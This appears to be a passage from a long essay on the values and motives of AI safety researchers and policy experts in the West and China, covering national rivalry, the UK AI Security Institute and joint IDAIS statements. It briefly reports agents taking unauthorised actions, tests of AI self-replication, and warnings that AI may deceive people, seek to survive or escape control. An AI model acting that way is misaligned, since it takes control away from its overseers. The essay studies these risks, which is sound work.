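Coxon's sacrifice is easier to verify, though it was limited. He told Mills that he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, but that he still owned OpenAI shares. Leaving also made him famous, since more than 100 million people saw his posts. His resignation is good evidence that he cared about something more than the Anthropic shares, and his criticism of OpenAI went against his remaining financial interest.

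### Telling a motive from a rationalisation

When the facts change, someone who was rationalising usually finds a new excuse to do the same thing, instead of changing course as they would if the stated reason were their real motive. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible would be much more informative if he said in advance which test results would convince him. If Anthropic then got those results and carried on, outsiders would know that it hadn't been acting on its belief that AI can be made safe.

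Researchers could also ask techno-optimists to choose between two hypothetical futures. In one, specialised systems deliver new medicines as quickly as a superintelligence would, but nobody builds anything more general. In the other, their own company builds the superintelligence first. Someone who mainly wants the cures has no reason to prefer the second future, so choosing it would suggest another motive, such as winning the race or meeting a new kind of mind. People can easily give hypothetical answers they wouldn't act on, so the answers would be more convincing if they matched the projects people choose to work on.

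A better test will come in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can first sell or give away most of their shares. If the shares were keeping worried people at the company, resignations and public criticism should then increase. Some people would leave only because they no longer needed a salary, so it would be important to see how many took lower-paid safety work elsewhere. It would also help to compare company staff with safety researchers at universities and government institutes, who don't own shares in their employers. If both groups made similar estimates of the risk but only the shareholders opposed a pause, money would be a likely explanation, although people who oppose pauses may also be more willing to join a company.

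### AI's benefits against the four checks

The wish for cures for diseases and less poverty passes on extent, since probably every main group of safety researchers shares it. Even Soares counts a cure for ageing among the things AI could do. But some of them don't want anyone to build the advanced AI that techno-optimists expect to provide these benefits, so the narrower value, that people should build advanced AI for its benefits, fails.

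Wanting advanced AI built explains the motives of Amodei and people like him well, if their accounts of themselves are accurate. It doesn't explain why Gao or Coxon acted, since both talked mainly about survival. A researcher can hope that AI will cure cancer and still do safety work only because she is afraid of AI.

This value is weakest on distinctness because accelerationists want the same benefits and usually say so more loudly. Techno-optimists differ from accelerationists in believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that is a belief about cause and effect rather than a value.

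This view counts against a permanent ban on any superintelligence that people could safely build, and it implies that every delay has a downside that someone should justify. But people who hold it can still disagree about whether to wait another year, because that also depends on how much safer they think the extra year would make them and whose lives they think count.

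## Impartial concern for humanity and loyalty to a nation among policy experts

Policy experts who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether their compatriots should count more than foreigners. Cosmopolitans think every person counts equally, and they see an AI catastrophe as a loss to everyone. National-security experts put their own country first, sometimes together with its democratic allies. They fear AI accidents too, but they also fear that a rival government will use AI to dominate them.

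A cosmopolitan doesn't have to be an effective altruist. She can give a stranger in Lagos the same moral weight as a neighbour without believing that she must do the most good she can or having any view about people not yet born.

Loyalty to a country comes in degrees. Most patriots think their government may spend more on schools at home than abroad, but few think it may poison another country's rivers. Similarly, a mother may spend her savings on her own child, but she may not endanger other people's children by speeding to get hers to school on time. Racing to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone is more like speeding, because it endangers other people. A moderate patriot can therefore object to it for the sake of foreigners as well as compatriots. The Defense Department's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" makes national loyalty and impartial concern for humanity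 sound further apart than they are.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that everyone will be safer if democracies are well ahead in the race for superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

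A dictator with that advantage could conquer other countries. If he also had robot police and soldiers programmed to obey him, he would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. A Chinese dissident could accept that reason, and it would no longer be a reason to favour the United States if the country became a dictatorship. But Aschenbrenner also writes that "the United States must win", so he may be loyal to the country as well as to its system of government.

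His main argument about safety is that only a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing it. Suppose the leader needs to stop for six months to make sure it can control its systems. A country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but one that was two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would be tempted to skip the checks. A government that cares only about its own citizens could therefore reduce the danger to everyone by building a large lead. This is probably the best argument that national loyalty can serve humanity, because it doesn't depend on governments being altruistic, which they seldom are.

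Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty with China fanciful. In his view, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built a few more gained little. With AI, a few months of secret work might be decisive, and each side would expect the other to cheat. He would rather wait until the United States is clearly going to win. It could then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

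### Why a rival might not wait

A government that saw it was about to lose might attack before anyone offered it a deal, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement on AI Risk. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that states put their own survival first. If one country is close to building a superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. The country could lose control of the system and endanger people everywhere, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. A rival would probably start by spying and tampering with training runs, then attack the computers that run the data centres' cooling and power, and fire missiles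 only if those measures failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it will deter every great power from racing to build superintelligence, even if none of them cares about people in other countries.

Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is mostly about facts. He expects a country that is certain to lose to negotiate, while they expect it to sabotage the winner first. He too warns that the incentive to strike first will initially be tremendous.

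Such a standoff is risky because a nervous government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. But they don't want the standoff to last for decades, and hope the threat of sabotage will push countries towards inspections, so their plan ends up fairly close to a treaty backed by force.

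Cosmopolitans also make a simpler objection to Aschenbrenner: two countries can't both be ahead. If American and Chinese officials both accept his argument, each will respond to the other's progress by going faster, and neither will get the spare time that was supposed to make the lead safe. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a national struggle makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that the twentieth century failed to remove existential threats because governments put their nations' security above humanity's. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* suggests that cooperating countries should instead pool their best researchers in a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory.

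A democracy might also win the race and then stop being democratic. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that elections, legal procedures and public debate can keep up with AI and the military competition around it. If they can't, the error correction that Aschenbrenner values may disappear in the winning country too.

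These replies work well against a crash programme that rivals can see, but less well against Aschenbrenner's most urgent recommendation, which is to stop China from stealing American companies' methods and trained models. Better security preserves a lead without threatening anyone very much, and a cosmopolitan could support it because it also keeps dangerous systems from terrorists. The case for the race itself depends largely on whether China would race anyway. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese government's intentions, but thinks the United States should plan for it to make an all-out effort.

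### Selling chips and sharing research

The two outlooks are easier to compare in a single decision, such as whether to sell advanced AI chips to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. They propose licences that record where every chip is, and chips that switch themselves off if smugglers move them across a border. They mainly want to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states, although one of their examples is a shipment smuggled from Singapore to China.

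Suppose two advisers agree on what would happen if their country sold chips to a rival. The rival's hospitals and drug companies would use the chips to save 200,000 people, all in the rival country, and its army would use them in ways that kill 50,000 people in the advisers' own. The cosmopolitan adviser favours the sale because it saves more people than it kills. The patriot favours it only if she gives a foreigner's life more than a quarter of the weight of a compatriot's. Since they agree on the facts, any disagreement about the sale must be about values.

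Now suppose the sale would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. With about eight billion people in the world, that is 800,000 expected deaths, and both advisers oppose the sale. They disagreed when the sale helped one country and harmed another, but extinction would kill the people of both.

Sharing safety research with the rival is more attractive to a patriot, since an accident there could kill people at home. But a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, so the advice depends on what the rival would do with it:

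| | Rival would use it to prevent accidents | Rival would use it mainly to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| **Cosmopolitan** | Share | Withhold, if a closer race is more dangerous |
| **Patriot** | Share | Withhold |

Two advisers who disagree about whether to share may well care about an accident for the same reasons but have different expectations of the rival.

A conflict of values is more likely when the rival would do both. Sharing a method might make a catastrophe slightly less likely and the rival's victory much more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which meant losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. An adviser who thinks this way will withhold the method, but she needn't be a nationalist. A cosmopolitan could also think a worldwide dictatorship would be terrible for everyone, including the dictator's own people. One test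 is whether she would still withhold the method from a rival that was sure to govern the world no worse than her own country would. If she would, she is probably putting her country first. If not, she is mainly worried about how this rival would behave.

### What machine-learning researchers trusted in 2019

Some older survey evidence suggests that AI researchers were less attached to national institutions than the American public was. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked in autumn 2019 how far respondents would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), and compared the answers with a 2018 survey of American adults:

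| | Machine-learning researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 (those working in the US) | 1.56 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Importance of managing risks from US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

About 58% also strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation worked on them. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, so most didn't object to all military work.

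The results are weaker evidence about loyalty than they seem, because a patriot can distrust her country's generals, and some of the researchers working in the United States presumably came from other countries. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought competition with China was dangerous but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China rated the issue at 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those who had studied in Europe.

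Zhang and colleagues call their respondents an "emerging epistemic community", but they surveyed machine-learning researchers in general, and only 15% of respondents described themselves as very familiar with AI safety. The answers also predate ChatGPT and the US restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and critics suspected that national security was displacing concern for people generally. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute's original mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in a speech in Munich, where he talked about risks to "our people, their way of life" and about keeping the democratic world in the lead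 (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

Kyle also said that the institute's scientists were not there to decide what counts as bias. Ten days later he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities they had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. But in 2023 the government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things the institute would probably test for. According to the trade association techUK (2025), neither is among the six risk areas in the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias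 in AI*).

The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control, the danger most closely associated with AI safety. One of the six areas is AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, and the institute has built 50 tasks to test whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects. Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The government therefore changed what the institute did about bias, but mainly changed how it presented the work on loss of control.

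The audience for the institute's results may have narrowed too. In 2023 the government promised to make the institute's work available to the world, though it would share findings only where this was safe. In Munich, Kyle said that the results of testing models from different countries would go to Britain's allies and not to the public. The government's page for the *AI Security Institute* now gives its mission as providing "governments" with a scientific understanding of the risks, and the mission no longer mentions humanity. But the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that the institute still shares good practice with research bodies across the world's major economies.

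Ministers chose the name and gave the speeches, so none of this shows that the institute's researchers changed their values. A researcher who joined in 2023 to protect humanity could do much the same work on runaway systems in 2026. Better evidence would be whether those who studied bias left, and whether people who applied after the change gave different reasons than earlier applicants did.

The national framing may have helped fund work that benefits other countries. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the funding by saying that Britain must be able to protect its people, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute finds a dangerous fault in a model and the company fixes it, users in Kenya are safer too.

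National priorities can also limit safety testing, even among allies. The Trump administration stopped foreign testing bodies from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, though by October 2026 the British institute was testing them again. The administration may have wanted to prevent leaks of secrets, but while the restriction lasted, fewer experts were looking for faults in systems that could also harm Americans.

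### Concern for humanity against the four checks

Equal concern for every person fails the extent check, because national-security experts give their compatriots priority. A weaker principle, that people in every country matter and nobody may risk all their lives, comes much closer to passing. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the death of everyone the worst foreseeable outcome of an American crash programme. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" should win the race but also avert the existential risks that any winner would still face. To pass, the weaker principle would also have to be common among Chinese researchers.

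It is hard to tell whether national-security experts who work on extinction risks are motivated by concern for humanity or loyalty to their country, because extinction would kill their compatriots along with everyone else. A better test would be a danger that threatened only foreigners. For example, an AI system might help criminals shut down old power grids in poor countries but be unable to harm modern ones at home. An expert who worked hard on that problem would be showing concern for humanity, since her own country would gain nothing from the work.

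Concern for humanity is only weakly distinctive, since most people would say they care about humanity. The machine-learning researchers trusted the United Nations more than the American public did, which may reflect a difference in this concern, but few of them worked on AI safety.

The weaker principle rules out some gambles. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton said that a chance above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near that figure with AI, and worry that competition could lead governments to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. Concern for humanity counts heavily against accepting such a risk to beat a rival. It helps much less in choosing between a treaty and keeping democracies ahead, because supporters of each think their own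 policy is less likely to get everyone killed.

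## How Chinese and Western scientists justify AI safety

AI safety researchers share a rule against gambling with everyone's lives only if those in China hold it too. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have signed several joint statements on AI safety that list much the same dangers. The scientists' reasons are harder to compare because signatories negotiate the wording and Chinese scientists often use their government's vocabulary.

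### Five joint statements

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) started in October 2023. Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University and won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarizes the first four dialogues, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) has the full fifth statement in Chinese and English.

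| Dialogue | Dangers the signatories stressed | What they appealed to |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, reckless competition | Humanity's survival, existing institutions |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives; weapons | Humanity's survival, as in the Cold War |
| Venice, September 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | All of humanity; safety as a "global public good" |
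| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and escape from human control | Human wellbeing |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks | Lives, public health, infrastructure, national security, public trust, AI's benefits |

The early signatories wrote about the fate of humanity. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that those in Oxford thought AI might pose an existential risk and also worried that even well-aligned systems could disempower existing institutions. Silicon UK quotes the Beijing signatories on "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a similar warning from Venice.

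The Shanghai signatories came closest to ranking their values. In the Chinese subtitle, they asked for the alignment and human control of advanced AI "以保障人类福祉" ("to safeguard human wellbeing"). In this wording, control is a means to wellbeing.

In London the signatories wrote about hospitals, water supplies and mass casualties. They added that a disaster could destroy public trust and waste AI's benefits, much as Chernobyl damaged nuclear power. These narrower stakes suit the meeting's subject, attacks by criminals and terrorists. They also mean that a parent, a patriot or an engineer who wants new medicines could sign without hesitation. The signatories did not mention human rights, democracy or future generations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, another international appeal, lists human rights violations among the dangers.

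The signatories aren't a random sample of either country's scientists. Toby Ord, who helped start effective altruism, signed in Beijing, as did the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

### Controllable by whom?

Five phrases come up repeatedly when Chinese scientists and officials explain what AI should be like:

| Phrase | Translation | Main origin | Nearest Western counterpart |
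|---|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控 | Safe, reliable and controllable | State policy | Trustworthy AI under human oversight |
| 发展和安全并重 | Equal weight to development and security | State policy | Gaining AI's benefits without a catastrophe |
| 以人为本 | Putting people first | Ancient statecraft, now state policy | Human-centric AI and human rights |
| 人机共生 | Symbiosis of humans and machines | Philosophers | Coexistence with AI, and AI welfare |
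| 公平普惠 | Fair benefits for all | State policy | Global justice |

The *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, lists "safe, reliable and controllable" alongside "fair." The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, includes the same four qualities. A scientist who uses these terms today may believe in them deeply or may just be following convention.

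The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". In July 2025, several Chinese research institutes published a set of 安全 promises for AI companies to sign, and the English title used both words, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (Secrss, 2025). British ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in their institute's name, a distinction that 安全 doesn't make.

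The other word, 可控 ("controllable"), does not specify who controls the system. Western safety researchers usually mean that people can correct or stop it, and Chinese officials use the word this way too. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting illustrates the problem of control with the British AI Security Institute's report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

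But 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") has an older meaning in Chinese technology policy. In the mid-2010s, banking regulators used it to describe computer systems that didn't leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The foreign ministry's 2023 initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or disturb another country's social order. An official could therefore worry about a chatbot that spreads foreign propaganda even if its operators can switch it off.

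Western language is vague as well. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which asks for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", a phrase governments can agree to without saying whose trust matters.

### Development and security

Chinese officials nearly always mention development alongside security. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, Xue Lan (薛澜) of Tsinghua introduced China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes at the Paris summit in 2025. The association's English name is "China AI Safety and Development Association", but its Chinese name puts development first.

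Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a rule that every gain in AI capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, progress would follow a 45-degree line. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the rule is more a statement of priority than a calculation. It is still more demanding than a general call for balance, because it implies that developers who can't make systems safer should stop making them more capable.

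The closest Western view is that of people like Dario Amodei, who work on safety because they want AI's benefits. Russell (2023) also told US senators that safe artificial general intelligence could bring enormous benefits. The Chinese and Western views differ partly in who is meant to benefit. Amodei talks about patients and the world's poor, while Chinese officials also mean their country's growth. But American officials would usually include their own country's growth too, so this is as much a difference between scientists and governments as between China and the West.

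### People first, and harmony with machines

The phrase 以人为本 appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese work on statecraft that describes the people as the foundation of a ruler's power and the state as secure when they are in good order. This gives a ruler a reason to look after them, but it doesn't give them rights against him. The ministry's 2023 initiative uses the phrase more generously. Its stated goal is the common wellbeing of humanity, on condition that AI developers protect the security of society and respect people's rights and interests. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), issued by the conference's organisers in Shanghai in July 2026, added workers' dignity.

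Western advocates of human-centric AI more often start from what an individual can demand of a company or government. *Ethical roots of Chinese AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, treats this as the main contrast with China, whose more collective outlook it traces to Confucianism, Legalism, Taoism and communism. That history is too broad to predict what a particular scientist believes. Official documents aren't a reliable guide either, since China's one-party government listed democracy and freedom among humanity's common values in the 2023 initiative.

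Harmony has clearer philosophical roots. In the *Analects*, Confucius praises people who live in harmony without being the same (和而不同). A committee of government advisers chaired by Xue made "harmony and friendliness" the first of its eight AI principles in 2019, so the idea also has official backing.

Philosophers have taken the idea of harmony further. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai on the risks and ethics of superintelligence, discusses symbiosis between humans and machines and ethical contracts with them. Contracts normally bind both sides, whereas control puts one side in charge. Someone who wants symbiosis might therefore object to keeping a conscious machine under permanent control, as would some Western researchers who worry about AI welfare. "Harmony" and "controllable" could thus lead to opposite conclusions, even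 when they appear in the same list of principles.

### Fair access and the two public goods

The Chinese government stresses fairness between countries more than the joint statements do. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Daily, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026). DW reports that he wanted to prevent "new historical injustices". In the same speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Xi asked how everyone could benefit from AI if the divide between countries kept widening.

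China also has an interest in this argument. American restrictions have blocked it from buying some of the most advanced technology, and Xi complained about the "overstretching" of national security, as Fortune (2026) reports. This self-interest doesn't make the concern for poorer countries false. Scholars at Fudan University argue that China should help these countries build their own computing centres, train their own specialists and test systems for safety, because selling them equipment could create a new dependence.

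The scientists and the Chinese government both use the term "public good", but they make different arguments with it. In Venice the scientists called AI *safety* a global public good (全球公共产品). In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Protection from human extinction fits this definition. But the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI itself a public good. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), is more cautious and has "can also be" (也可以是) where the English has "is".

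The first claim supports sharing safety research. The second supports sharing models and computing power, which are much less like public goods because two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. Someone could accept both claims, but they conflict when a powerful model would help both poor countries and terrorists.

Some evidence suggests that governments care more than scientists about access. In more than 1,500 submissions to consultations before a 2026 UN meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These rankings aren't specific to China. Western scientists also mention fairness. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote, includes large-scale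 social harms among AI's risks.

### How the scientists differ

Zeng Yi (曾毅), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is among the most direct about human survival. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction and that nobody had given a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people. That year he also signed the Statement on AI Risk and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence might "see humans as humans see ants". Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks.

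These quotations come from MIRI's memo, and MIRI had a reason to select them because it wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence. They show that some senior Chinese scientists speak about extinction, but not how typical those scientists are.

Xue argues from mutual interest. He told Euronews (2025) that "rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". Even a government that cared nothing for foreigners could accept this, because radiation crosses borders, as a runaway AI system would. His argument is therefore useful for persuading governments but is weak evidence of his own values. Zhang's proposals in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), to research red lines and build safety into systems from the start, are also compatible with many motives.

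Two other Chinese scientists differ from Zeng as much as Amodei differs from Yudkowsky. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a detailed blog post, follows their views over several years:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, hoped in 2015 that humanity would merge into the evolution of a "superbrain" less narrow-minded than people are. He wasn't sure whether it would be an angel or a devil. He signed the 2023 pause letter, but later said that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.
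- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped to found AI research in China, wants systems that people can control and explain. But he also thinks intelligent machines need some freedom, and that people "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". In 2022 he was more worried about fraud with fake videos than about future machines.

Anyone who values human control for its own sake would reject Huang's superbrain, though someone who only wants people to flourish might accept it. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

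Chinese and Western scientists may also agree partly because they have read and heard the same arguments. Huang endorsed the Chinese translation of Russell's *Human Compatible*. In Shanghai in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a largely Chinese audience that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Scientists can accept such arguments without sharing the values of the people who make them.

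### What a public text can reveal

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ so much that it would be unwise to infer from the text how the signatories weigh lives against money. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a mistake, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, and a translator can easily be out by a factor of ten. The versions also define "non-state actors" differently. In English they have the "intent and capacity" to misuse AI, while in Chinese they are people acting without a government's authorisation.

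Logogram suggests that Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but can speak fairly freely where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Some may talk about safety mainly to join an international class of farsighted experts. Logogram considers it unlikely that their statements about safety are propaganda for foreigners, since many come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

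Western scientists also face pressures. Bowman works for a company that sells AI, and American researchers who want government work have a reason to talk about national security instead of effective altruism.

A scientist's statement about AI safety is better evidence of real concern if it was made before such statements became routine. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a scientist really cares about losing control of AI. At today's conferences, perhaps 90% of those who care would call for "controllable" AI, but so would 60% of those who don't, because it is the official phrase. Hearing it raises the observer's estimate only to 60%. Ten years ago, perhaps 40% of those who cared would have raised the subject, compared with 5% of the others, so a scientist who raised it then would increase the estimate from 50% to 89%.

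By this reasoning, Huang's 2015 article and a 2021 paper in which he and six colleagues discussed uncontrollable AI are better evidence of concern than anything he says at a government conference now. Consistency is also evidence of concern, and Yao has signed all five joint statements, as the lists for the first four and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) show. But repetition is weaker evidence when signing demands little and the signatory helped found the series.

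The scientists' actions are more informative than their statements. Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with some of China's best research on dangerous capabilities, but says Huang's academy has produced little safety research. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Yao, Xue and the former diplomat Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until a government adopts it. If that is right, some official language may come from the scientists, so using it isn't necessarily a sign of obedience.

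Concordia AI, an organisation that studies and promotes AI safety in China, collected Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI. It found growing attention to power-seeking systems and to chemical or biological misuse, beyond the earlier focus on offensive content and bias. This suggests that researchers are doing more than helping companies comply with censorship rules, although they may also choose topics because they are funded or fashionable.

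Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) treats the Shanghai statement as a sign of growing agreement on extreme risks. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so he helped create the agreement his organisation was reporting. The same newsletter lists 16 sessions on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, up from 15 the year before, a small increase that should temper enthusiasm.

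None of this replaces asking researchers privately. The 2019 survey by Zhang Baobao and colleagues compared machine-learning researchers who had studied in China and Europe, but few respondents were safety specialists. A better study would interview Chinese and Western safety researchers in their own languages, promise anonymity, and ask about choices instead of slogans. It could ask, for example, whether they would accept a wise AI system that nobody could switch off if it kept everyone healthy. Researchers who feared surveillance might still give cautious answers, so interviewers would need to earn their trust first.

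### "Controllable" against the four checks

In both China and the West, a "controllable" AI system is one that people can correct or stop, but the word doesn't always express the same value. Suppose a Chinese hospital depends on an obedient American system that its maker could withdraw at any time. That would satisfy someone who means only technical control, but not someone who means national independence. If a government uses an obedient system to silence its critics, both may be satisfied, but someone who values control because it protects citizens' freedom will object. All three views exist in both China and the West. European governments, for example, also worry about depending on foreign technology.

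Controllability is nearly widespread enough to count as a shared technical aim, though Zhang Bo doubts that complete obedience is possible or desirable. It hasn't been shown that researchers value controllability for its own sake, and the Shanghai signatories treated it as a means to human wellbeing. Concern for people everywhere is better supported as a shared value. Chinese signatories have repeatedly warned of a catastrophe for all of humanity, which is some evidence that the rule against risking everyone's lives is not just Western. This evidence covers a small group of senior scientists, so it doesn't establish what younger Chinese engineers think.

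The early writings and Zhou's research programme are better evidence of motive than the phrase itself. The word "controllable" doesn't set the scientists apart, because Xi, American officials and company heads all want AI under human control.

It does give some guidance, which the London signatories followed when they recommended delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, and developers can't recall them. Fudan University's scholars count open-source models among the public goods China offers the world, so Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin accepted a limit on something their country likes to provide. The limit applies only to the most capable systems, and the government also called for safety rules on open-source AI in its 2025 plan, so the two men weren't defying official policy. But they put preventing attacks ahead of immediate access, which a general commitment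 to "development and security" wouldn't have required.

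## Protecting people alive today

The scientists who signed the London statement didn't need to mention future generations, because an AI disaster that killed everyone alive today would kill about 8.2 billion people. Preventing that may be reason enough to spend a career on AI safety. If so, the field doesn't depend on longtermism, and researchers could share the goal of preventing such a disaster whether or not they think about the distant future.

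### The argument from future people

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) made a stark version of the longtermist argument. It estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars, and supposed that advanced technology could support ten billion people around each. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

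Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could provide, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reasoned that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

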